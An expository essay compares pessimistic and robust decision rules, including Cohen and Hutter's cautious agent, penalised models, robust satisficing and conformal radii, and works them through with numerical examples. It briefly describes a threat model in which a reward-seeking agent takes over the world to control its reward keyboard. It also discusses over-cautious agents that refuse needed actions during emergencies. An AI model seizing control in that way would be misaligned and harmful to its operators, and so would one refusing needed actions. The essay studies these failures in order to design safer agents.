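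The theorem protects against every new event whose copy has enough weight, whether the event is good or bad. Cohen and Hutter derive the corollary that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent, because any plan that includes one has a pessimistic value of zero from then on. The agent therefore has no reason to take control of a power station for the first time, but also no reason to try a new medicine.

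The cutoff β determines which new events have a copy that is certain to keep its veto. Suppose the truth has a posterior weight of 0.5, the agent ignores at most one ten-millionth of the weight, and a model's prior weight halves with every extra bit in its program. A copy is then certain to keep its veto if describing E takes at most 22 extra bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. To guarantee the veto for an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent would have to ignore less than one part in 2^1001. Copies for all other new events with descriptions that short would then have a veto too, and many of these events would be harmless or useful.

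The mentor can remove some of these vetoes. If the mentor makes E happen and rewards continue, the copy's prediction is false and it loses all its weight. A copy in which rewards stop at the second occurrence of E is unaffected. But the weights of all such copies add up to at most 1, so at most ten million of them can each have a weight above one ten-millionth. Enough demonstrations will therefore remove every copy that is certain to have a veto.

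Some useful vetoes come from ordinary models. In the post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen describes an agent in Oxford that can explain its rewards either by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that relied on the keyboard explanation might take over the world to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations expects a takeover to leave the operators unsatisfied, so it does what they want. Cohen's intuition is that this requires a much lower β than the safety theorem does. The argument is informal, but the operator explanation is plausible enough for the set to include it, and so keep its veto, without including every far-fetched model.

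### When doing nothing is costly

Cohen considers excessive caution a graceful failure. That is reasonable for a research prototype, because its developers can see that it is idle and change its settings. The view is less convincing when the status quo is getting worse.

A commenter on the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent observed that such an agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. Suppose a leak will reduce its rewards from 0.9 per step to 0.01 unless someone opens a valve that nobody has opened before. If the copy for opening the valve is among the top models, the pessimistic value of opening it is zero, so the agent prefers 0.01 and leaves the valve shut.

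The mentor can still help, because the agent defers if a simulated mentor would do better by more than a random amount. In one example, Cohen and Hutter draw this amount uniformly from between 0 and 2. If the simulated mentor opens the valve and earns 0.9, the agent has about a 45 per cent chance of deferring at each step. An emergency can therefore make the agent much more likely to ask for help. The failure is graceful only if a mentor is available, knows what to do and acts in time.

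Many agents may also stop at once. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter asked whether waiting for help is safe if all the well-behaved systems might block at the same time. If 1,000 controllers each need help 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, a control room has about ten requests at any moment, but it has 1,000 if the controllers share a set of models and the same unfamiliar event stops them all.

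Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. He instead assumed that the agent has some chance of taking the worst action rather than the best at each future step. This resembles mixing in a share ε of a bad outcome and lets the designer choose how much pessimism to apply.

If losses are limited, an agent with a widened set can still respond to emergencies. Suppose a leak will cause a loss of 500 if the agent keeps to the status quo. Under the original models, opening the valve prevents the loss, but under Q it may lead to a loss of 10,000. The margin is 500, and opening the valve can lose at most 9,500 more than the status quo, so the agent opens it if ε is below 5 per cent. For the accident machine, ε had to be below 0.019 per cent. The designer can therefore choose an ε that blocks actions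 for minor convenience but still lets the agent act in a serious emergency.

### Catastrophes that cancel

A catastrophe can block an action only if the action makes it more likely. Under a mixture of m and Q, the difference between the action a and the status quo s is

(1 − ε)(E_m[a] − E_m[s]) + ε(E_Q[a] − E_Q[s]).

If Q is an asteroid strike that is equally likely and equally bad under both options, the last term is zero. The action still ranks higher, even if the asteroid destroys everything of value.

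The same applies to part of the risk of fire. Suppose the building has a 0.1 per cent chance of burning down even when the machine is idle. Under the 2 per cent accident model, with a loss of 10,000 from a fire, the action compares with the status quo as follows:

| Chance of fire if the machine runs | Action minus status quo |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 1.92 |
| 0.11% | 0.92 |
| 0.12% | −0.08 |

Either option loses at least 10 on average from fires, but only the difference in fire risk affects the decision. An agent that counts the fire risk of running the machine but treats the idle machine as perfectly safe would wrongly refuse to run it in the first two cases.

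The cancellation works only if the agent uses the same model for both options. If it compares the action under one model with the status quo under another, it may count the asteroid against the action but not against the status quo.

The model in which God punishes people who take the ferry on Tuesdays doesn't cancel, because its catastrophe depends on the action. A mirror-image model, in which God punishes people who stay at home, can balance it if the agent averages its models and gives the two equal weight. Under unanimity, adding the mirror image doesn't remove the veto, because each option still does worse than the other under one of the two models. The agent therefore keeps to whichever option is the status quo. If it normally took the ferry, the same set would stop it from staying at home.

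The maxmin rule gives a different answer. Suppose that under the ordinary model the ferry is worth 4 and staying at home is worth 0. Suppose also that the set allows a share ε of a model Q to be mixed in, where Q punishes either the ferry or staying at home with a loss of 10,000. The worst case is then 4(1 − ε) − 10,000ε for the ferry and −10,000ε for staying at home, so the agent takes the ferry for every ε below 1. Widening the set therefore doesn't bring back the veto under maxmin if Q may be equally bad for both options. But the agent has no promise of improvement, because the ferry may be the option that ends in ruin. If the designer knows that staying at home is safe and leaves out the model that punishes it, the agent stays at home once ε is above about 0.04 per cent.

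A designer could remove the veto by allowing only catastrophes that the agent's choice doesn't affect, but this would remove any protection against a fire the machine itself causes. It is better to limit how much the choice can change the chance of a catastrophe. In the fire example, a limit of 0.01 percentage points lets the machine run and covers any fire risk up to that limit.

### Votes in an infinite set

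A supermajority rule might seem to solve the problem, since one far-fetched model can't outvote thousands of sensible ones. But a widened set usually has infinitely many members, and "two thirds of the models" then has no definite meaning. Suppose a designer widens the accident set to every rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Models below the break-even rate of 3.85 per cent approve the action. Their share depends on how the designer spreads the votes:

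| Votes spread evenly over | Share that approves |
|---|---|
| the accident rate | 38% |
| the logarithm of the accident rate | 79% |
| the average number of uses between accidents | 98% |

All three sets contain the same models, but with a threshold of two thirds, the agent refuses in the first case and acts in the other two.

Listing the models doesn't determine what share of them approves, because the share depends on the order of the list. If infinitely many models approve and infinitely many reject, a list that alternates between them gives each side half of the votes. A list of the same models that takes two approving models for every rejecting one gives approval two thirds.

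The designer therefore has to give each model a weight, as Cohen and Hutter do. If the set is countable and the weights add up to 1, some finite group of models has at least 99 per cent of the weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first two models have three quarters of the weight, so whenever they agree, they decide any vote that needs two thirds. The result depends heavily on the prior and very little on the number of models.

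A weighted vote can greatly reduce how often an agent has to ask for help. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter proposed a voting rule for an imitator that has to predict one of two actions. The rule assumes that each hypothesis makes definite predictions, that harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most h, and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least t. The imitator starts by discarding every hypothesis with weight below t, and later drops any that makes a false prediction. It chooses the action with more weight behind it if the lead is more than h or if the remaining hypotheses all agree. Otherwise, it asks the person it is imitating.

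If the lead is more than h, the harmful hypotheses can't have decided the vote, because the same side would win without them. When the imitator asks, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer removes about half of the remaining weight. The weight can halve only about log₂(1/h) times before the total is close to h. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight t or more, which can happen about h/t times. With h = 0.001 and t = 0.00001, this comes to about 110 questions, whereas unanimity could require nearly 100,000.

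The saving depends on h/t, and a commenter who replied thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more. The rule also doesn't protect against dangers that only a model with very little weight predicts. In the earlier example, the copy in Cohen and Hutter's theorem had a thousandth of the true model's weight, so the true model would outvote it every time. A weighted vote can stop far-fetched models from blocking harmless actions, but the agent then loses the theorem's protection against unprecedented events.

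### Choosing the radius

Econometricians face a similar choice when they combine a precise estimate that may be biased with a noisier one that isn't. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) discusses two estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout. The more precise one, 0.26 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09, relies on an assumption that may be false. The other is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.14. The precise estimate has the lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) as long as its bias is below about 0.11.

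A researcher who can bound the bias by B can find the way of combining the two that does best in the worst case within that bound. If the true bias is greater than B, the error can grow without limit. Choosing too small a radius for a set of models carries the same risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' stylised account, a committee chooses B to satisfy its most sceptical member. Widening the set to satisfy everyone therefore gives that member a veto. Suppose a committee's members think the accident models could be off by total variation distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent. If the committee uses 2 per cent, it must reject the action, although either smaller radius would allow it.

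Armstrong and colleagues propose an *adaptive* estimate that doesn't require choosing B. It uses the gap between the two estimates as a noisy sign of the bias, and gives the precise estimate less weight when the gap is large. In the newspaper example, its mean squared error is at most 44 per cent above that of a researcher who knows how large the bias could be. Testing the assumption first, and trusting it fully if it passes, can lead to an error 118 per cent above that benchmark. This happens when the bias is about twice the standard error of the gap, because a bias of that size is large enough to matter but the test misses it about half the time.

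Different committees can accept the adaptive estimate if each loses little by using it instead of its own preferred choice. But the method needs the second, unbiased estimate, and an agent that has never tried an action has no comparable estimate to check its models against. Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to robust planning methods that assume the transition probabilities are approximately known in every state. To know them that well, an agent would have to observe every failure it is supposed to avoid.

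Setting separate limits for different errors makes the task easier, but only for dangers that someone has thought to list. Under the earlier formula, getting the overall distance below 0.019 per cent, the level needed to guard against the fire, would take roughly 80 million trials. If the designer already trusts the 2 per cent limit on accidents and needs only to keep the chance of fire below 0.019 per cent, about 15,600 uses without a fire are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

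Some effective altruists argue that beliefs about unlisted possibilities are badly underdetermined. Suppose a designer who thought the list was complete learns about the fire. The discovery may be a reason to expect more missing dangers, but how many depends on how likely the designer was to notice one if few were missing and if many were, and nobody has good figures for those probabilities. The possibilities people notice are also a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting and whom they talk to. Dividing the unknown into categories doesn't remove the problem, because each category has its own unlisted possibilities.

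They make this argument about actions judged by all their effects on everyone, including effects in the far future, and conclude that one often can't say whether such an action is better than doing nothing. They accept that smaller problems are usually less sensitive to what people haven't thought of. The owner of an ordinary machine can ask an insurer how often similar machines have caused losses that nobody expected, and set ε accordingly. The owner of the first machine of its kind has no such records to use. If one engineer puts the chance of an unlisted loss of 10,000 at 0.01 per cent and another puts it at 0.03 per cent, the first will run the machine and the second will leave it off, and neither has data that could persuade the other.

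## Can a promise extend beyond the set and weaken with distance?

A set widened by a fixed radius still has an edge, and the agent's promise holds in full up to that edge but disappears just beyond it. An agent can avoid this by considering every distribution and giving those farther from the models less influence.

### A penalty for distance

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use the term *structured models* for the models that a decision maker has reasons for, such as a policy maker's climate models. They call all other distributions *unstructured*. Nobody believes in any particular one of them, and the decision maker uses them only to work out what could happen if the structured models are wrong.

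Let M be the set of structured models, and let D(P) be the distance from a distribution P to the nearest model in M. The agent chooses the option a with the highest

V(a) = min over all P of (E_P[a] + ρD(P)),

where ρ is the *penalty weight*. Distant distributions get a large penalty added to their expected value, so they rarely produce the minimum. A low ρ makes the agent more cautious because it lets more of them count.

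The promise takes one line to derive. V(a) is the smallest of these sums, so for every P,

E_P[a] ≥ V(a) − ρD(P).

The true distribution is one of the distributions P, whether or not it belongs to M. The action is worth at least V(a) if the true distribution is in M, and this lower bound falls by ρ for each unit of distance from M if it is not.

The version that is easiest to compute, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed, measures distance by relative entropy, so D(P) is the smallest R(P‖m) for any m in M. If x is the payoff from the action, then

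V(a) = min over m in M of −ρ ln E_m[exp(−x/ρ)].

The worst distribution for a given model is found by multiplying the model's probability for each outcome by exp(−x/ρ), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the 2 per cent accident model and ρ = 100, an accident gets 0.02 × e, or 0.0544, and a safe use gets 0.98 × exp(−0.04), or 0.9416. After rescaling, the accident rate is 5.46 per cent. At that rate the action is worth −1.68, and adding the penalty of 2.08 gives a V(a) of about 0.41, so the agent acts. With ρ = 50, V(a) is about −2.56 and the agent refuses. It acts only when ρ is above about 84.5.

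The 2 per cent model gives the lowest value of the three, so it determines V(a). The table compares the resulting promises with the action's true value.

| True accident rate | True value | Promise, ρ = 100 | Promise, ρ = 50 | Maxmin promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.92 | 0.41 | −2.56 | 1.92 |
| 3% | 0.88 | 0.19 | −2.67 | none |
| 5% | −1.2 | −1.22 | −3.37 | none |
| 10% | −6.4 | −8.02 | −6.77 | none |
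| 20% | −16.8 | −29.41 | −17.46 | none |

At a weight of 100, the promise for a 5 per cent truth is only 0.02 below the true value. But the agent does act, and it loses 1.2 each time. The promise limits how bad the action can be but doesn't guarantee an improvement on the status quo. When the agent's models are right, its promise is also weaker than the one under maxmin, at 0.41 compared with 1.92.

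### Refusing what every model favours

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from two rankings of the options. The first contains only comparisons that the decision maker could defend to other people. It places one option at least as high as another only if this holds under each structured model separately, where the value of an option under model m is

min over all P of (E_P[a] + ρR(P‖m)).

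This is a unanimity rule that uses penalised values instead of expected values, and it also leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranking determines what the agent does, so it has to rank every pair.

Two axioms connect the two rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to preserve every comparison in the first. Caution requires it to favour an option with a certain result over an uncertain one unless the first ranking favours the uncertain one. With some further axioms, these imply that the agent judges each option by its lowest value across the structured models. Caution resembles Bewley's inertia, but it favours options with certain results rather than the status quo as such.

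Maxmin is the special case in which every distribution outside M has an infinite penalty. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that it is also the only case in which the agent always follows its models when they agree. By contrast, an agent with ρ = 50 refuses the action even though all three accident models give it a positive expected value.

The size of the stakes also affects this agent's choice. Suppose the owner can buy a machine one tenth the size, which gains 0.4 or loses 10. With ρ = 50, its penalised value is about 0.17, so the agent runs it, although it refuses the full-sized one. If the agent can choose any size, it picks about a third of the full size. An ordinary maxmin agent that rejects the full machine in favour of a guaranteed 0 would reject every smaller version too. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent in their framework must be a maxmin agent if its comparisons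 with guaranteed results never depend on scale in this way, so a designer who wants the penalty has to accept that the agent's choices can change with scale.

This seems a reasonable way to act on doubtful models, since a small machine limits the damage if they are wrong. But ρ has to be set in the units of the payoffs. If the owner switches from dollars to cents, ρ has to rise a hundredfold to produce the same choices.

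### Outcomes that the models exclude

A serious weakness of relative entropy is that it gives no promise when the true environment allows an outcome that every model in the set rules out. Under the 0 per cent accident model, the action has a penalised value of 4 at every weight, because a probability of zero multiplied by exp(−x/ρ) is still zero. An agent that held only this model would always run the machine, however low its designer set ρ. If the true rate were 5 per cent, D(P) would be infinite and the agent would have no promise. The same happens with the three-model set if there is a chance of fire.

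This follows from one of the axioms. If every structured model is certain that two options will have the same result, the agent must treat the options as equal, even if they differ in some event that all the models exclude. Without that axiom, the theorem also allows distances such as total variation, which stay finite for excluded outcomes.

If the distance is total variation and the weight is the range of payoffs R, the promise is the earlier bound, v − δR. It covers the fire only if the designer included the fire's loss in R.

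Relative entropy behaves very differently if a model gives the fire a tiny positive probability rather than zero. Suppose the 2 per cent model gives it probability f. With ρ = 100, the formula multiplies f by exp(100), about 2.7 × 10^43. The agent therefore ignores the fire if f is exactly zero, but refuses to run the machine if f is above about 1.5 in 10^46, which is an extreme form of the single-model veto.

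Raising ρ to 10,000, about the size of the largest loss, partly solves this. The agent then refuses only if f is above about 0.011 per cent. But with that weight, the promise for a 5 per cent accident rate falls to about −161, which is of little use, and no single weight works well for both dangers.

A second version of the criterion replaces relative entropy with half the chi-squared divergence. The penalised value for the accident machine is then the expected value minus the variance divided by 2ρ. With ρ = 100, this value is 0.86, and the agent refuses only if f is above about 1.7 in a million. The veto is much less extreme, but outcomes the models exclude still have no effect.

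Another problem is that the paper's unanimity rule uses a separate worst distribution for each option. Suppose the building has a 0.1 per cent chance of burning down whether or not the machine runs. The owner would lose 10,000 in a fire, plus another 10 if the machine were running. Under the 2 per cent accident model, running the machine is still better by about 1.91 on average. With ρ = 100, however, the worst distribution for each option makes the fire almost certain. The penalised values are about −9,319 for running the machine and −9,309 for leaving it off, so the extra loss of 10 leads the agent to leave it off.

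A designer can avoid this by applying the criterion to the difference between the action and the status quo, as with the cancelling catastrophes earlier. The 10,000 then cancels, and the difference has a penalised value of about 0.39, so the agent runs the machine. If the status quo has a fixed value, as in the basic accident example, the two methods give the same answer.

### Controlled deterioration in robust optimisation

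Engineers arrived at a similar idea without using probabilities. Ordinary robust optimisation looks for a plan that works for all data in an *uncertainty set* and guarantees nothing outside it. *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006) gives the example of a communication network. Building the network to carry the traffic from an exceptional event with the usual short delays would cost too much, but the planners don't want it to lose that traffic either. They could reasonably accept longer delays, as long as the delays stay under control.

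They therefore treat the uncertainty set U as the normal range of the data z. A plan has a guaranteed cost σ with *sensitivity* α if

cost(z) ≤ σ + α × dist(z, U)

for every possible z. They apply the same condition to constraints, so a plan may violate a limit by at most a fixed multiple of the distance from the normal range. As α goes to infinity, the requirement outside U disappears and the ordinary robust problem returns.

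In the accident example, z can be the accident rate, with a normal range from 0 to 2 per cent. Each extra percentage point lowers the expected value by 1.04. If the sensitivity is set to the same 1.04 per point, the floor on the action's value is 1.92 in the normal range and −1.2 at a rate of 5 per cent. If the designer wants the floor to fall by only 0.5 per point, the floor in the normal range has to drop to −51, because the condition must hold even when an accident is certain. Declaring rates above 10 per cent physically impossible raises that floor to −2.4. Ben-Tal and colleagues let planners exclude impossible data, but their guarantee does not cover anything beyond that limit.

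They also allow a separate sensitivity for each kind of data, such as domestic and international traffic. This helps with the fire, because the owner can allow a drop of 1.04 for each percentage point of accident risk and 100.04 for each point of fire risk. A single penalty weight on relative entropy has to cover both risks and can't cover them well, as the calculation with ρ = 10,000 showed.

The distributional version replaces z with a distribution P and the cost with an expected cost. If the distance is D(P) and the sensitivity is ρ, the lowest guaranteed cost σ is −V(a), so the condition is the penalised criterion with the sign reversed.

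### Fixing the target first

The designer can also choose the floor and let the agent work out how fast it declines. Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Robust satisficing* fixes a target τ and chooses the option with the lowest *fragility*, the smallest k for which

E_P[a] ≥ τ − kD(P) for every P.

With relative entropy as the distance, the accident action has a fragility of 100 for a target of 0.41, about 146 for a target of 1 and 5,300 for a target of 1.9. The action would miss any target above 1.92 even if the 2 per cent model were exactly right.

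The status quo always yields 0, so its fragility is zero for a target of 0 or below, and the agent stays. For any higher target, the status quo falls short and its fragility is infinite. The agent therefore acts for every target above 0 up to 1.92, however fragile the action is. When the only choice is between acting and staying, minimising fragility adds no caution unless the designer also limits how much fragility the agent may accept. A limit of 100 with a target of 0.41 would give the same rule as the penalised criterion with ρ = 100 and a bar of 0.41.

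Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, study a learner with many more options. In each round the learner picks a setting, an adversary shifts it by up to some unknown distance, and the learner sees the shifted setting and a noisy reward. One algorithm picks the setting with the lowest fragility. The other picks the setting that an adversary could shift furthest without the reward falling below the target. Both use optimistic estimates of the reward so that they explore.

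Their first result limits the total shortfall below the target over T rounds. The limit has two parts. One grows roughly as √T for a standard class of very smooth functions, and the other is

B × (the sum of the adversary's largest possible shifts),

where B limits how quickly the reward can change with distance. If B is 2 and the adversary can shift each choice by 0.1, the second part adds 0.2 per round for as long as the learner runs. Saday and colleagues prove that in some problems no algorithm can avoid this part. For example, if one of two options pays 1 and the other 0, a strong enough adversary can always move the learner to the second.

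If each round is instead judged against the target minus the lowest achievable fragility times the possible shift, only the first part remains, so the learner does nearly as well as the graded promise of the least fragile setting. The second algorithm achieves the same limit against the full target, but only if some setting meets the target whatever the adversary does.

In a synthetic experiment with 100 runs, Saday and colleagues compared these algorithms with a robust optimiser that needs to know the adversary's range. They gave it the right range, half that range and four times that range. When the adversary could shift choices by 0.5, the second algorithm consistently met the target of −10, while the robust optimiser did badly when given a wrong range. When the adversary could shift choices by 1.5, the target was out of reach and every method kept falling short. A compromise between the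 two algorithms, whose promise declines slowly at first and then faster, had the smallest shortfall.

They also tested the algorithms on choosing insulin doses between 0 and 15 units in a diabetes simulator. The patient announces how many carbohydrates a meal will contain, but the actual amount differs by an error with a standard deviation of 32, about the carbohydrates in two slices of bread. The robust optimiser did best when its range matched this error, but both satisficing algorithms beat it when the range was wrong.

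So if someone knows a good radius, it is still better than a target. Saday and colleagues argue that a clinician can more easily choose a target for blood glucose than a range for errors in meal reports, which is plausible. But the synthetic experiment used several ranges and only one target, so it can't show how much a badly chosen target would hurt performance. The learner also needs to know B and a class of functions that contains the reward function, so the method avoids assumptions only about the adversary's shifts.

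### Measuring distance by past errors

A graded promise is hard to use if nobody knows how far away the truth is likely to be. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, estimate this from a forecaster's past errors using *conformal prediction*:

1. Choose a score that measures how far an outcome is from its forecast, and compute it for cases that played no part in training the forecaster.
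2. Sort the scores. With 99 cases and a desired reliability of 90 per cent, take the 90th smallest as the radius η.
3. If the next case is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is at most η with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

A plan with cost target τ and fragility k then costs at most τ + kη with the same probability. If k is 2 and η is 3, the cost exceeds the target by more than 6 in at most 10 per cent of cases. Another of their results bounds the chance of missing the target by more than a chosen margin. The bound is the share of past cases in which fragility times score exceeded that margin, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 independent cases and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points.

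This works even if the forecaster is wrong, as long as its future errors resemble its past ones. An agent that starts running a machine harder than anyone has before can't assume they will. The 90 per cent is also an average over situations, so a method that is always right on nine days out of ten and never on the tenth would meet it. Zhao and colleagues note that no useful method can guarantee reliability in every situation without further assumptions.

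They tested the radius on a *fractional knapsack* problem, in which a buyer with a limited budget chooses how much of each item to buy without knowing exactly how useful it will be. At a nominal reliability of 95 per cent, their sets contained the true values 94 or 95 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for sets built by clustering similar past cases. Purchases averaged a usefulness of between 1,291 and 1,310 with their sets and 663 with the clustered ones, while a robust method that ignored the forecasts bought nothing.

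Trusting the forecast completely gave the highest average, 1,311. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of protection can lower the average by very little, but it doesn't show that the buyer needed it.

In a second test, with 40 past samples and 1,000 new cases, they compared their satisficing method with an older one that measures distance from the distribution of past outcomes. They set targets at 50 to 95 per cent of what a buyer with perfect information would have achieved, a figure that a real buyer doesn't know in advance. As the target became more demanding, the older method more often found no feasible plan, while theirs still found one in most cases.

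### Choosing the weight, the target or the radius

Zhao and colleagues prove that choosing a target can amount to choosing a radius. Their theorem requires a convex set of possible decisions, a single uncertain objective and some technical conditions. For any target in the relevant range, there is a radius for which the least fragile decision also has the best worst case. That radius is one divided by the rate at which the lowest achievable fragility rises with the target.

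The accident machine meets these conditions if the owner can choose its size, treats the 2 per cent rate as the forecast, and uses relative entropy as the score. For a target of 1.5, the owner runs the full machine. The matching radius is about 0.0017, which covers accident rates up to about 2.9 per cent, so anyone who picks this target is guarding against those rates, even if they don't realise it.

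For targets between 0 and about 1.06, the owner picks a machine whose size is about 0.94 times the target. These targets all correspond to a radius of 0.0069, where the worst rate equals the break-even rate of 3.85 per cent. Every size has a worst-case value of exactly 0 at that radius, so the owner needs the target to choose a size. Zhao and colleagues found a similar step-like pattern in the knapsack problem.

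So choosing the target and the penalty weight partly brings back the problem of choosing a radius. But even if the weight is badly chosen, the agent's promise is still correct at every finite distance, though the agent may act when it should refuse. An agent whose radius is too small has no promise when the true environment is outside that radius.

For a given action, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight before stating the promise, because the inequality holds for every ρ. In the earlier table, the promise with ρ = 100 is stronger for true accident rates from 2 to about 8.4 per cent, and the one with ρ = 50 is stronger above that. At each distance, the best promise over all weights is exactly the worst case. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the best weight is about 110 and the promise is −1.2. The agent needs a single weight only when it has to decide whether to act.

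In the theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, that number expresses how much the decision maker fears misspecification. An observer could in principle infer it from choices. For example, someone who trusts the 2 per cent model most and runs a machine about a third of the full size behaves as if ρ = 50. But this doesn't show whether that much caution is appropriate.

Data can help set the weight. If the true accident rate were 5.46 per cent, the worst rate for ρ = 100, about 220 observed uses would typically favour it over the 2 per cent model by a factor of 100. An owner who has watched thousands of uses under the same conditions and found no such evidence can reasonably choose a higher weight. Lanzani's learning agent makes a similar adjustment automatically, but neither method works for an action that nobody has tried.

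Watson and Holmes suggest computing the highest expected loss among all distributions within relative entropy C of a model and examining how it changes with the radius C. At C = 0 the method gives the ordinary expected loss, and as C grows it becomes more like Wald's rule. They trace the approach to control engineers, who treated noise as an opponent of limited strength, and to Hansen and Sargent, who brought it into economics.

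They also measure the distance only over quantities that affect the loss. Suppose a model, like model B in the earlier example, is right about accidents but wrong about the irrelevant red light. Its distance is zero when measured only over accidents. Including the light would raise the distance to 0.082 and, with ρ = 100, needlessly lower the promise by 8.2.

An analyst using this method can report the radius at which the best action changes, and the owner can judge whether it is large enough. For the accident machine and the 2 per cent model, the radius is 0.0069, which the owner may find easier to judge as an accident rate of 3.85 per cent. The owner still has to consider the fire separately, because relative entropy leaves it out.
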